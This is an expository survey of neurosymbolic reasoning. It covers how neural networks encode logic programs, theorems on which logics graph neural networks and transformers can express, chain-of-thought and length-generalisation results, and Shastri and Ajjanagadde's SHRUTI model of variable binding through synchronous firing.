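The rules that 0 is even and that n + 2 is even whenever n is even entail even(0), even(2), even(4) and so on without end, so a network with one unit per atom would have to be infinite. Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda prove in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks* that feedforward networks can compute the consequence operator for propositional programs but can only approximate it for first-order programs, which have variables.

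One approach is to cut the program down to a finite set of filled-in rules and use the propositional method on those. Another is to represent an infinite set of atoms by a single real number. For the even numbers, let the first digit after the decimal point be 1 if even(0) is true, the second be 1 if even(1) is true, and so on. The consequence operator then becomes an ordinary function:

f(x) = 0.1 + x/100

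The 0.1 encodes the fact that 0 is even, and dividing by 100 moves every digit two places to the right, as the rule requires. Starting from 0, repeatedly applying f gives 0.1, 0.101, 0.10101 and so on. Each application shrinks the distance between any two values by a factor of 100, so the sequences from all starting points approach the same value, 10/99 = 0.101010…, whose 1s mark exactly the even numbers.

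Hölldobler, Kalinke and Hans-Peter Störr used this approach in 1999 for a class of acyclic programs. The function is usually much more complex than this one, but a network with enough hidden units can approximate it as closely as anyone likes. However, all the atoms share the precision of one number, so in the example an error of 0.0001 already makes it impossible to tell whether 3 is even. According to Bader and Hitzler, the first results established that suitable networks exist but gave no practical way to construct them, and algorithms for this appeared only in 2005. Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler (2007) then built recurrent networks for first-order programs and reported experiments supporting the method's feasibility.

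Most current systems instead represent a predicate's arguments as inputs. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe a network that receives images of two handwritten digits and has one output unit for the statement that the first digit is smaller than the second. Each pair of images is a separate atom, but all pairs share that output unit. Designers add rules to such a network by penalizing it during training when its outputs violate them. The network learns to follow the rules approximately, and it can do so in unintended ways. For instance, a classifier trained only to obey the rule that every picture shows either a cat or a dog, but not both, can satisfy it by calling every picture a cat.

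### A definition of encoding

These networks represent knowledge in such different ways that it isn't obvious what they have in common. Odense and d'Avila Garcez proposed a single condition, called semantic encoding, for when a network represents a knowledge base, meaning a set of sentences in some logic. The condition uses interpretations. An interpretation assigns true or false to every atom. The models of a knowledge base L are the interpretations that make all its sentences true, and M(L) is the set of these models.

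The definition has three components:

- An encoding function, i, assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network. It may depend only on the visible units, not the hidden ones.
- X∞ is the set of states that the network reaches in the long run, from any start. These may be resting states or states that it keeps returning to in a cycle.
- An aggregation function, Agg, combines the interpretations from all those states into one set, usually by taking their union or their intersection.

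The interpretations that the network N represents as a whole are then

M(N) = Agg({i(x) : x in X∞})

If M(N) is not empty and lies within M(L), the network is a neural model of L. Everything in L is then true of the states in which the network ends up. To be a semantic encoding, it must also meet a stricter condition for every other knowledge base L′:

L entails L′ exactly when M(N) lies within M(L′)

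This rules out networks that satisfy sentences L doesn't entail. One of Odense and d'Avila Garcez's examples is a network of two units, A and B, for the sentence "A and B are both true or both false". From any starting state, the network ends up alternating between both units on and both off. Together, these two states represent exactly the models of the sentence, so the network encodes it. A network that always settled with both units on would be a neural model of the sentence but not an encoding, because it would also make A true, which doesn't follow from the sentence.

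For logic programs, the definition comes down to three requirements. Some state of the network has to represent each model of the program. Both the network and the operator T must always reach a fixed point. And updating the network must have the same effect as applying T:

i(N(x)) = T(i(x))

Here N(x) is the state the network reaches from x after the number of passes needed for one application of T. If the equation holds at every step, the states at which the network stops changing represent exactly the fixed points of T.

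Odense and d'Avila Garcez used this to supply a correctness proof that KBANN had lacked. For a simplified version with 0-or-1 units and no negation, they proved that acyclic Horn clauses and feedforward networks with positive weights are equivalent. To turn clauses into a network, they make an "and" unit for each rule and an "or" unit for each atom that is the conclusion of several rules. To turn a network into clauses, they go through every possible state and write a rule for each unit that the state switches on at the next step. The rule's conditions are the unit's inputs that were active in that state. Because the weights are positive, additional active inputs can't switch the unit off, so the rule holds in every state. The rules contain no cycles because activity never flows backwards.

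The proof covers the translation of rules into a KBANN network. It may not cover the trained network, because backpropagation can make weights negative and smooth units can output values other than 0 and 1. Another option for networks that don't match a standard logic is to change the logic. *Neural logic programs and neural nets* (Antić, 2024) introduces a new class of logic programs and proves it equivalent to networks of units that output 0 or 1.

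Odense and d'Avila Garcez measure partial success with a fidelity score, which is 1 if the network is a neural model of the knowledge base and lower otherwise. One version is the probability that the network's output satisfies the sentences. For example, if the network gives three independent statements probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, its fidelity to "the first two are true and the third is false" is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192.

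By this definition, ordinary training is also a kind of encoding. A set of labelled pictures is a knowledge base of separate facts, such as "picture 17 shows a cat", and a network that has learned all the labels is a neural model of it. Satisfying the definition therefore shows that a network has a general rule only if L contains one.

### Mappings that do the reasoning themselves

A serious objection to the definition is that it puts hardly any limits on the encoding function i. By this definition, a network with a single unit that is always on can encode any consistent knowledge base. If i assigns the set of all models of the rules of chess to the state "on", the network meets every condition for encoding those rules, and with a different i it encodes the family relations in the Bible.

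Philosophers have discussed this problem in debates about whether the mind is a computer. Hilary Putnam argued that every physical system implements every automaton under a suitable matching of states. John Searle argued that, on this view, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. Even a simple gate can be reinterpreted. A unit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 means true and 0 means false, but it computes "or" if those meanings are swapped.

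d'Avila Garcez and Odense accept that arbitrary encoding functions would make the definition meaningless, and they respond by restricting them. In the strictest version, each visible unit stands for one atom, and its activity alone determines whether that atom is true. Once 1 means true and 0 means false, a network with three visible units and three atoms allows only six readings, one for each way of pairing them. But this version excludes any knowledge base with infinitely many atoms. A looser one lets some units specify which atom is in question while another gives its truth value, as in the network that compares two digits.

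d'Avila Garcez and Odense also consider what would make an encoding function legitimate in general. Some philosophers require a system's states to carry information about the outside world, and others require the relations between its parts to mirror those in the computation. d'Avila Garcez and Odense are particularly interested in a third view, which requires the computation to benefit the organism. For networks, this would mean that an encoding should affect how well the network learns its data. They admit that nobody has yet worked out general conditions for this. This test of what a network encodes would also be of little use for Hölldobler and Kalinke's network, which draws correct conclusions without learning anything.

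A better reason to accept Hölldobler and Kalinke's network is that its encoding function does none of the reasoning. The function specifies only which unit stands for which atom, so when the rules change, the weights have to change but the function stays the same. Somebody who knows the function but not the rules can read off conclusions they hadn't already worked out. To write down the function for the always-on unit, however, somebody first has to work out all the models of the rules of chess, and different rules would need a different function.

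This defence is strongest for networks that people build, because the designer assigns the units to atoms before the network runs. When a network has learned from examples, researchers have to look for a mapping after training, and the more freedom they have in choosing it, the less they learn about the network from a good match.

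## Which logics graph networks and transformers can express

Hölldobler and Kalinke's method produces a separate network for each logic program. More recent theorems cover a whole design at once, such as every transformer of a certain kind, whatever its weights. They compare two ways of answering a yes-or-no question about an input: running a network and checking whether a logical formula is true. A network and a formula match if they give the same answer on every input of any size, with the network's weights held fixed. If every network has a matching formula and every formula has a matching network, the design and the logic are equivalent. If every network has a matching formula but not the reverse, the logic is only an upper bound on what the design can do. Because matching depends only on inputs and answers, these theorems avoid the arbitrary encoding functions that cause problems for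 semantic encoding.

### Graph networks and graded modal logic

The input to a graph neural network is a graph, such as a molecule or a family tree. Each node has a vector, which at first records only the node's type, or "colour". In each layer, every node v adds up the vectors of its neighbours u and combines the sum with its own vector:

new x(v) = σ(x(v)C + Σ x(u)A + b)

C and A are matrices of weights, b is a list of constants, and σ clips every number to between 0 and 1. All nodes use the same weights.

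Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, matched these networks to graded modal logic. Its formulas start from colours and combine them with "not", "and" and "at least N neighbours satisfy this formula". An example is "this node is red and has at least two blue neighbours". In the matching network, each component of a node's vector stands for one part of the formula. Let R be 1 if the node is red and 0 otherwise, let T stand for "has at least two blue neighbours", and let F stand for the whole formula. Two clipped steps compute it:

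T = σ(number of blue neighbours − 1)

F = σ(R + T − 1)

| Node | Blue neighbours | T | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | σ(2) = 1 | σ(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 |
| Red | 1 | σ(0) = 0 | σ(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 |
| Blue | 2 | σ(1) = 1 | σ(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 |

For "at least N neighbours", the constant term is 1 − N. The same weights work on a graph with ten nodes or ten million. Martins and Vilela Mendes needed new weights for every new logical constant, but this network applies one rule at every node, and the grounding takes place in the nodes' activity. The variable in "this node" can therefore stand for any node, including nodes in graphs the designer never saw.

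Barceló and colleagues also proved the converse for properties of nodes that a first-order formula can define. A network of this kind can compute such a property only if graded modal logic can express it, however the network combines the vectors. The restriction to first-order properties is necessary because networks can also compute some properties that first-order logic cannot define. For example, a network can check whether a node has more blue neighbours than red ones by computing σ(blue − red), but no first-order formula can do this for graphs of every size.

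The main weakness of these networks is that information travels only one link per layer. This prevents them from recognising the property "this node is red and there is a green node somewhere in the graph" in every graph. In a chain of L + 2 red nodes, recolouring the last node green makes the property true of the first node, but an L-layer network still gives that node the same answer as before. If the green node is in a part of the graph that isn't connected to the red node, no number of layers is enough.

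A global readout fixes this. In each layer, the network also sums the vectors of all nodes in the graph and gives every node the total. Barceló and colleagues proved that networks with readouts can express every formula in C², which is first-order logic with two variables and quantifiers of the form "there are at least N". For example, to determine whether some node not linked to this one has at least two blue neighbours, the network counts the nodes with that property in the whole graph, counts them among this node's neighbours, and checks whether the first number is larger.

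They left open whether C² was also an upper bound. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (2025) showed that it isn't, by constructing networks for first-order properties that C² can't define. The exact logic is still unknown, but Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, found two restrictions that each give an exact match for first-order properties. One limits how the network adds up neighbours, and the other limits how many neighbours a node can have. In both cases, the matching logic is graded modal logic with counting over the whole graph.

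Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, start from a network's behaviour instead of its architecture. Networks whose "yes" outputs never change to "no" when the graph gains new nodes correspond to existential graded modal logic, which can express that a node has certain neighbours but not that it lacks them.

Barceló and colleagues also trained networks on some of these properties. For "this node is red and the graph contains a blue node", a single layer with a readout reached 100% accuracy, even on graphs larger than those in training. On line-shaped graphs, seven layers without a readout reached 89%, while always answering "no" would have scored about 80%. A harder formula had three nested conditions about nodes not linked to the current one. Three-layer networks with readouts reached 80% on it, and 75% on larger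 graphs, where guessing would have scored about 50%. Adding layers brought no significant improvement, although the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for a deep enough network. On a real dataset of protein interactions, readouts didn't help.

### Hard attention and temporal logic

A transformer takes a sequence of symbols as input and keeps a vector for each position. For each position, an attention step scores other positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of those positions' vectors. A small feedforward network then transforms each position's vector separately. These steps form a layer, and the number of layers, called the depth, stays fixed however long the input is. With future masking, which is common in language models, no position can use information from later ones.

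Theorists usually study transformers as recognisers of formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all correctly matched sequences of brackets, and a transformer recognises it by accepting the strings in the set and rejecting the rest.

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that transformers with hard attention are equivalent to linear temporal logic (LTL). In hard attention, each position takes the vector of the single position with the highest score instead of a weighted average. LTL formulas describe what holds at earlier or later positions. For instance, "b since a" is true at a position if an a came earlier and every symbol in between is b.

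LTL defines exactly the star-free languages, which are built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language, because they are exactly the nonempty strings of a's and b's that don't start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The language of all strings with an even number of a's is not star-free, so no hard-attention transformer can recognise it.

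The proof uses a small programming language that translates into transformers and back. One of its programs checks brackets nested at most two deep. It first marks every adjacent pair "()", then ignores the marked brackets and checks that, among the rest, the next bracket after each "(" is ")" and the one before each ")" is "(". In "(())(()())", this leaves "()()", so the program accepts the string.

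The equivalence assumes strict masking, under which a position can't attend to itself, and no position encodings. Without strict masking, the network can't distinguish a symbol from several copies of it in a row. Numerical precision doesn't matter, because each position receives only one other vector per layer, so it can take only finitely many values. Each additional layer lets the network recognise more languages.

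### Soft attention and numerical precision

Actual transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average, and results about what they can express depend heavily on rounding. If a position attends equally to n symbols, each weight is 1/n. When n is large enough, 1/n falls below the smallest positive number the computer can represent and rounds to 0. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) calculates that a standard 16-bit format allows equal attention over up to about 67 million symbols, but an 8-bit format over only about 2,000.

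They therefore studied transformers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the length adds a constant number of bits. They proved that first-order logic with majority quantifiers can express anything such a transformer computes. A majority quantifier is true if at least half of all positions satisfy a condition. For example, a string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's if at least half its symbols are a, at least half are b, and no b comes before an a. The result allows position encodings and holds with or without masking, but it's only an upper bound. Merrill and Sabharwal believe many sentences of this logic have no matching transformer.

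Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, found that transformers that round everything to a fixed precision, with strict future masking and no position encodings, are exactly as expressive as a small part of LTL whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position". This logic can define the set of strings that begin with *a* but not the set of strings that end with *a*.

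One might expect rounding to defeat even this operator, because with too many earlier a's the attention weights all become 0. Li and Cotterell get around this with a second layer. Suppose the precision is so low that attention works only when it has a single position to cover, and the task is to say at each position whether there was an earlier a:

| Symbol | a | b | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
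| Correct answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First attention layer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Symbol is a, and first layer gives 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second attention layer, looking for marks in the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either attention layer gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer fails from the fourth position on, where there are two earlier a's. But only a limited number of a's can receive a mark before the first layer fails, so the second layer always has few enough positions to cover.

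Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, relaxed the rounding slightly. Their transformers use fixed precision everywhere except in the sums inside attention, which can grow with the input, and this allows them to count. These transformers are equivalent to C-RASP, a language whose formulas compare how many positions so far satisfy various conditions. For example, brackets are correctly matched, however deeply nested, when the string contains as many "(" as ")" and the number of positions at which ")" has outnumbered "(" is 0. The second condition counts positions that themselves depend on counts, so the formula has depth 2 and requires a transformer with two layers. In general, transformers with k layers express exactly the formulas of depth k.

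In all four results, the number of layers is fixed while the input can be arbitrarily long:

| Attention | Precision | Masking and position | Logic | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Any | Strict masking, no position encoding | LTL | Equivalent |
| Soft | Fixed | Strict future masking, no position encoding | LTL with only "earlier" | Equivalent |
| Soft | Fixed except in attention sums | Future masking, no position encoding | C-RASP | Equivalent, layer for layer |
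| Soft | Grows with the logarithm of length | Masking optional, position encodings allowed | First-order logic with majority | Upper bound |

### What written steps add

A fixed number of layers limits how many inferences can follow one another in a single pass. In the circuit value problem, the input lists some starting values and a series of logic gates, each of which may use the results of earlier ones. The task is to find the output of the last gate:

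p = true, q = false

g1 = p or q

g2 = g1 and q

g3 = not g2

Here g1 is true, g2 is false and g3 is true. Like forward chaining, this can take any number of dependent steps.

A transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. The circuit value problem is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. If such a transformer could solve it in one pass, every polynomial-time problem would be in TC⁰, which complexity theorists generally assume is false.

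This limit no longer applies if the transformer can write down intermediate results, known as a chain of thought. It writes the value of g1, which becomes part of its input, and uses it to work out g2 in the next pass, so each pass evaluates only one gate. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. The transformer's depth and precision stay fixed, and its vectors grow only with the logarithm of the input length. In experiments, written steps also greatly improved accuracy on circuit evaluation and on composing permutations, especially for networks with few layers.

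*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of chain-of-thought steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer still can't decide whether a directed path connects two nodes of a graph, again under a standard assumption. So it couldn't always tell from a list of parents whether one person is another's ancestor. A number of steps proportional to the input length makes it more powerful on sequential problems. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that an idealised transformer can perform general-purpose computation. This transformer multiplies its attention scores by the logarithm of the input length and contains units with perfectly sharp thresholds. Without that scaling, soft attention can't stay focused on one position as the input grows.

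### Predicting generalisation to longer inputs

A transformer may be able to express a rule and still not learn it from examples. A common test is to train it on short inputs and see whether it still gives correct answers on longer ones. Li and Cotterell used this to check their theorem. They trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, with 15 runs per language. For comparison, they trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. These are some of the results:

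| Task | In the logic? | Transformer, best run | Transformer, mean | LSTM, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the first symbol | Yes | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Check the last symbol | No | 64.8% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Match brackets, no nesting | No | 87.7% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Match brackets, nested up to two deep | No | 83.4% | 64.2% | 100% |
| Check for an even count | No | 52.1% | 50.6% | 100% |

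At least one transformer run was perfect on each of the five languages the logic can define, but none was perfect on any of the seven it cannot, where the best score was 90%. The LSTMs' success shows that the training data contained enough information to learn every task.

The logic predicted these outcomes well, but it may not explain them. In theory, the limit comes from attention weights that round to 0, but Li and Cotterell point out that their strings were too short for this to happen. At these lengths, the network had enough precision to count brackets but still didn't learn to do so reliably.

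Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang's theorem also leads to predictions about depth. They tested these on strings of alternating blocks, such as aabbba, which has three. After each symbol, the network had to output whether the string so far already had the required number of blocks. In theory, k layers are enough for k + 2 blocks but not for k + 3. On four blocks, trained networks with one layer scored 22% and those with two scored 100%. On eight blocks, where the theory requires six layers, networks with five scored 75% and those with six scored 95%. The results matched the theory less well on 12 blocks, where ten layers should be enough but networks with ten scored only 62%.

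The C-RASP hypothesis is a broader conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that C-RASP can define. C-RASP can define brackets, but Li and Cotterell's logic cannot, and their results on brackets count against the hypothesis. Other experiments strongly support it, however, and Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, consider it the most predictive account they know of.

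*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) applies the idea to checking plans. Suppose a plan puts colours into a bag and takes them out. If the two actions strictly alternate for each colour, a transformer can tell whether red is in the bag by comparing how often the plan added and removed it. But if a plan can add red twice and then remove it once, the counts can give the wrong answer, and the network has to find the most recent action that affected red. C-RASP can't define the task of retrieving the latest of many updates, and transformers have failed to generalise on it.

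A proof supports the hypothesis but assumes an idealised learner. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this learner as training on longer and longer inputs and eventually settling on one algorithm. The proof doesn't establish how long the inputs have to be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that for C-RASP formulas of depth 2 or more, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the formula. A supporter could therefore blame any failed experiment on training strings that were too short.

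Zetzsche and colleagues discuss the language of strings with an even number of a's. C-RASP can't define this language, but it can define the version limited to strings with at most k a's, because a formula can list the allowed counts. Under the hypothesis, transformers should therefore succeed on the limited version, but they fail even with k = 50. Zetzsche and colleagues proved that for two restricted versions of C-RASP, the number of training examples needed grows at most exponentially with the size of the formula. For the even-number task, this gives an upper bound exponential in k. Checking whether a string has more than k a's takes a much shorter formula, so the bound is only polynomial in k. Transformers generalised much better on that task in their experiments, which fits their explanation that the failures come from too little data. However, an upper bound shows only that a certain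 number of examples is enough, not that a transformer trained on fewer must fail.

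## SHRUTI: binding variables by the timing of neural firing

SHRUTI is a network that Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde designed by hand to reason with rules and variables. Like the graph networks of Barceló and colleagues, it uses the same weights for every individual and keeps the bindings in its activity. But its units can only fire or stay silent, so they have no vectors to hold bindings. SHRUTI instead represents a binding by when a unit fires.

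In *From Simple Associations to Systemic Reasoning*, Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990) wanted to explain the inferences people make quickly and without effort, which they called reflexive reasoning. Their example comes from a version of Little Red Riding Hood. The wolf is about to attack the girl in the woods, but he hears woodcutters nearby and decides to wait. Readers immediately understand why, but spelling it out takes about eight steps. The wolf would have to approach her, she would scream, the woodcutters would hear, they would realise that a child was in danger, and so on until they hurt the wolf.

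An adult's common-sense knowledge may amount to millions of facts and rules, yet drawing inferences from it seems to take only hundreds of milliseconds. Shastri and Ajjanagadde concluded that the time must depend on the length of the chain of reasoning and not on how much the person knows. No system can achieve this for every valid inference, and they compared such a system to a perpetual motion machine. They therefore looked for a limited class of inferences that a network could make this quickly. *From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (1993), the expanded version of their work, describes a network that can encode millions of facts and rules and draw conclusions from them in a few hundred milliseconds.

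They also used only what they took to be the basic properties of neurons. A unit sends out only a level of activity, with limited precision, so it can't transmit a name or an address. No central controller directs the units, and weights can't change within tens of milliseconds.

### Roles and fillers that fire together

The network has a unit for each entity, such as John, Mary and a particular book, Book1. It also has a unit for each argument of each predicate, so "gives" has three: giver, recipient and given object. Active units fire short pulses at regular intervals, all with the same period. In the 1990 design, the period is about 10 milliseconds and a pulse lasts about 1 millisecond, so several pulses fit at different points, or phases, within a period. An argument is bound to an entity when their units fire in the same phase.

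An outside process enters the fact that John gave Mary Book1 by making giver fire in sync with John, recipient with Mary, and given object with Book1. "Mary gave John Book1" uses the same six units, but giver fires with Mary and recipient with John. The order of the phases doesn't matter. For "John gave someone something", only John and giver fire.

A rule consists of links between argument units. To encode the rule that people own what they receive, a designer links recipient to owner and given object to owned object. The giver plays no part in the conclusion, so that unit gets no link. Two more links, from owner to seller and from owned object to object for sale, encode the rule that owners can sell what they own. When an argument unit receives a pulse, it starts firing one period later in the same phase:

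| Period | In phase with John | In phase with Mary | In phase with Book1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | giver | recipient | given object |
| 2 | giver | recipient, owner | given object, owned object |
| 3 | giver | recipient, owner, seller | given object, owned object, object for sale |

The network infers in the second period that Mary owns Book1, and in the third that she can sell it. This takes 20 milliseconds, and no unit has to store or send Mary's name.

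None of these links connects a role to a particular entity. The rule about ownership therefore needs the same two links between roles whether the network represents ten people or a million, and it works for someone who has never received anything before.

### Answering a query from stored facts

The version that Shastri and Ajjanagadde worked out in the most detail uses backward chaining, so its links run from the roles in a rule's conclusion to the roles in its conditions. Each predicate also has an enabler unit, which is on while the network searches for an answer about that predicate, and a collector unit, which comes on when the search succeeds.

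A stored fact is a small circuit that detects a pattern of timing. Its main unit comes on only if it receives unbroken input from the enabler for a whole period. An argument unit interrupts this input whenever it fires, unless the entity that fills that argument in the fact fires at the same moment. In the circuit for "John gave Mary Book1", the recipient unit has no effect when it fires with Mary but interrupts the input when it fires with anyone else. If the query leaves an argument open, that argument's unit is silent and doesn't interrupt the input.

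Suppose the network stores this fact, along with the facts that Mary owns a ball and that John bought a car. The query is whether Mary can sell Book1.

1. An outside process turns on the enabler for "can sell" and makes seller fire with Mary and object for sale with Book1.
2. One period later, owner fires with Mary and owned object with Book1, which amounts to the query whether Mary owns Book1. The fact about the ball doesn't match, because owned object fires while the ball's unit is silent.
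3. After another period, the network tries two rules at once, since people own both what they receive and what they buy. Recipient and buyer now fire with Mary, and given object and bought object fire with Book1. The fact about the car doesn't match, but the fact about Book1 does. Its giver is silent, and its other two arguments fire with the right entities.
4. The matching circuit turns on the collector for "gives", which turns on the one for "owns" and then the one for "can sell". The answer is yes.

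When the query is whether Mary gave John Book1, the giver unit fires at the same time as Mary's unit while John's is silent, so the stored fact doesn't match. Martins and Vilela Mendes's network returned yes for reversed queries of this kind.

The network can also find out what Mary can sell, but it needs a second pass. After establishing that she can sell something, it makes "object for sale" fire in a phase of its own. The pulses travel back through the rules to the facts that supported the first answer, which make the units for their objects fire in the same phase. The units for the ball and Book1 then fire in phase with "object for sale", so both objects are answers.

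If the collector is still off after the pulses have had time to cross the network and return, the answer is no, even if the network merely lacks the relevant information.

### Speed and size

All rules can operate at the same time. Each rule in a chain adds one period, so in the forward version a conclusion that depends on *l* successive rules appears after *l* periods. Extra rules and facts add activity elsewhere but don't delay this conclusion. A query has to travel back to the facts and its answer has to return, but the time is still proportional to the length of the shortest proof.

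The size of the network is proportional to

r + f + a + c

where *r* is the number of rules, *f* the number of stored facts, *a* the total number of arguments and *c* the number of entities. An additional person costs one unit, whereas in Martins and Vilela Mendes's translation each new person adds weights to every predicate.

Each step takes longer in simulations with more realistic settings. Shastri (1992), in *Neurally motivated constraints on the working memory capacity of a production system*, stored the fact that John bought a Rolls-Royce and put three queries to the network. The network took 140 milliseconds to confirm that he had bought one, 420 to answer that he owned a car, and 740 to answer that he could sell a car, which required one more rule.

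These times would be the same in a much larger network, as intended. But if each further rule also added 320 milliseconds, a query with eight rules, about as many steps as the story of the wolf, would take roughly 2.7 seconds. Only short chains of rules fit into a few hundred milliseconds.

### How many entities fit into a period

Every entity in play needs its own phase. If T is the period and w is the width of the window within which two pulses count as simultaneous, the number of entities N can't exceed

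N ≤ T / w

The number of bindings has no such limit, because any number of roles can fire in phase with Mary. In the 1990 design, 10 milliseconds divided by 1 gives at most ten entities, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde lowered this to about seven to allow for noise. Two years later Shastri used measurements from the visual cortex of cats, which suggested a longest period of about 28 milliseconds:

| Window of synchrony | T / w |
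|---|---|
| 6 ms | 4.7 |
| 4 ms | 7 |
| 3 ms | 9.3 |

Shastri considered 6 milliseconds a conservative value and 3 milliseconds the smallest likely one. He estimated from these values that up to five entities would cause essentially no confusion, and that the upper bound was about ten.

Longer chains of reasoning can handle fewer entities, because small differences in the delays of the links accumulate. Suppose the period is 10w and each link shifts a pulse by up to 0.05w. Seven evenly spaced phases have gaps of about 0.4w between them, so each can drift by 0.2w before it meets its neighbour, which allows four links in the worst case. With five entities, the gaps are w and each phase can drift by 0.5w, which allows ten links. Shastri and Ajjanagadde proposed replacing each unit with a group of units to make the timing more reliable.

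Shastri found it remarkable that the limit was close to seven plus or minus two, the psychologist George Miller's estimate of the capacity of short-term memory. The agreement is weak evidence for the model because the estimates of the period and the window are so loose. Between 1990 and 1992, the first nearly tripled and the second grew up to sixfold, yet both sets of values gave limits around seven. Shastri also warned against confusing the memory used in reflexive reasoning with the memory that psychologists measure in memory-span tasks.

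### Inferences that SHRUTI can't make

The basic network can store any number of facts about a predicate, but only one fact or query can be active at a time. If "John gives Mary a book" and "Mary gives Tom a car" are active together, the giver role fires in phase with both John and Mary, and the firing doesn't show who gave which gift. The binding problem therefore recurs between whole facts instead of between roles and fillers.

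The designer can solve this problem by giving each predicate several banks of argument units, one for each active fact. With *k* banks, the number of units for a predicate grows with *k*, the number for a backward rule grows with *k²*, and an inference can take *k* times as long. A system with three banks therefore needs three to nine times as many units as a system with one. Shastri predicted that the brain would have no more than about three banks per predicate. To show that people have a similar limit, the 1990 report includes an exercise in which readers go once through "Susan loves Tom, John loves Lisa, Tom loves Mary, and Clara loves Tom" and then answer questions about who loves whom.

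Even a simple rule can use up a bank. To conclude that John is Jack's sibling because Jack is John's, the network has to hold two facts about "sibling" at once. Rules that apply to their own conclusions need another bank at every step, so the banks run out and the chain of inference stops after a few steps.

A different limit concerns variables that occur more than once. In the rule for grandparents,

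p(x, y) and p(y, z) → g(x, z)

the middle person, y, appears twice in the conditions but not in the conclusion. Suppose that b is a parent of c, and the query is whether b is a grandparent of c. Working backwards, the network would look for anyone who is a child of b and anyone who is a parent of c. Both exist, so it would wrongly answer yes. It can't check whether they are the same person, because the query gives y no filler and the corresponding units are silent.

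Shastri and Ajjanagadde therefore require any variable repeated in the conditions to appear in the conclusion too, and to have a filler by the time the network uses the rule. This excludes backward reasoning about grandparents, ancestors and most other transitive relations. They made an exception for categories. The network can infer that a canary is an animal by following dedicated links from canary to bird to animal, without applying a general rule. They saw no evidence that people are good at reflexive reasoning about transitivity in unfamiliar relations. This is a defence of the model as psychology, but it doesn't extend what the network can infer.

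The forward version doesn't have this problem, because the fillers are already active and a unit can detect whether two roles fire in the same phase. In Shastri's simulation, the network took 320 milliseconds to infer that John is jealous of Tom from the facts that John loves Susan and Susan loves Tom.

### Types, uncertainty and learning

Shastri and Ajjanagadde connected the rules to a hierarchy of types. Their network stores the fact that cats prey on birds and a rule that prey is scared of its predators. When the network is asked whether Tweety is scared of Sylvester, the units for canary and bird start firing in phase with Tweety, and the unit for cat fires in phase with Sylvester. The fact about cats and birds then matches, and the answer is yes. The network treats "cats prey on birds" as meaning that every cat preys on every bird, a consequence that Shastri and Ajjanagadde acknowledged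 was controversial.

Because the timing of a pulse carries the binding, they proposed using its strength to represent degrees of belief. A network told that Tom gave Susan a book could then conclude that she will probably read it. By 1999 Shastri had extended SHRUTI to handle uncertain rules and facts. That version could also represent negation and inconsistent beliefs, introduce entities that the input didn't mention, and search for coherent explanations of its observations. For negation, Shastri and Dean Grannes had given each predicate a second collector, which becomes active when the answer is a definite no. The psychologist Jacques Sougné thought this unrealistic, because negation is a general concept that people don't learn separately for each predicate.

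The designer supplies all these rules, so the evidence that SHRUTI can reason comes from networks wired by hand. The 1990 report offers no method for learning the rules, and argues only that learning them should be no harder than learning other structured representations in a network. Shastri later worked on learning relational rules and on how the hippocampus might rapidly form the circuits that store facts. Other researchers used the idea in networks that are easier to train. *Simple Synchrony Networks* (Lane, 2000) kept a separate phase for each entity but used standard units with smoothly varying outputs, and applied the networks to parsing sentences.

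### Was planning ever shown?

Kotseruba and Tsotsos list SHRUTI among the architectures that demonstrate planning, but Shastri and Ajjanagadde's examples don't involve any. To answer the query about selling Book1, the network works back from selling to owning and from owning to buying, which is a little like planning, but it finishes by confirming a fact that it already stores. If Mary has neither bought nor received the book, the network answers no and doesn't output a plan to buy the book and then sell it.

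A rule that turns on more argument units also can't represent actions that make old facts false. The network can infer that Mary owns the book after John gives it to her, but the links don't cancel the fact that John owns it. The story of the wolf comes closest to planning, since the wolf changes its mind after considering what would happen. Shastri and Ajjanagadde use the story to motivate the model and don't report simulating it.

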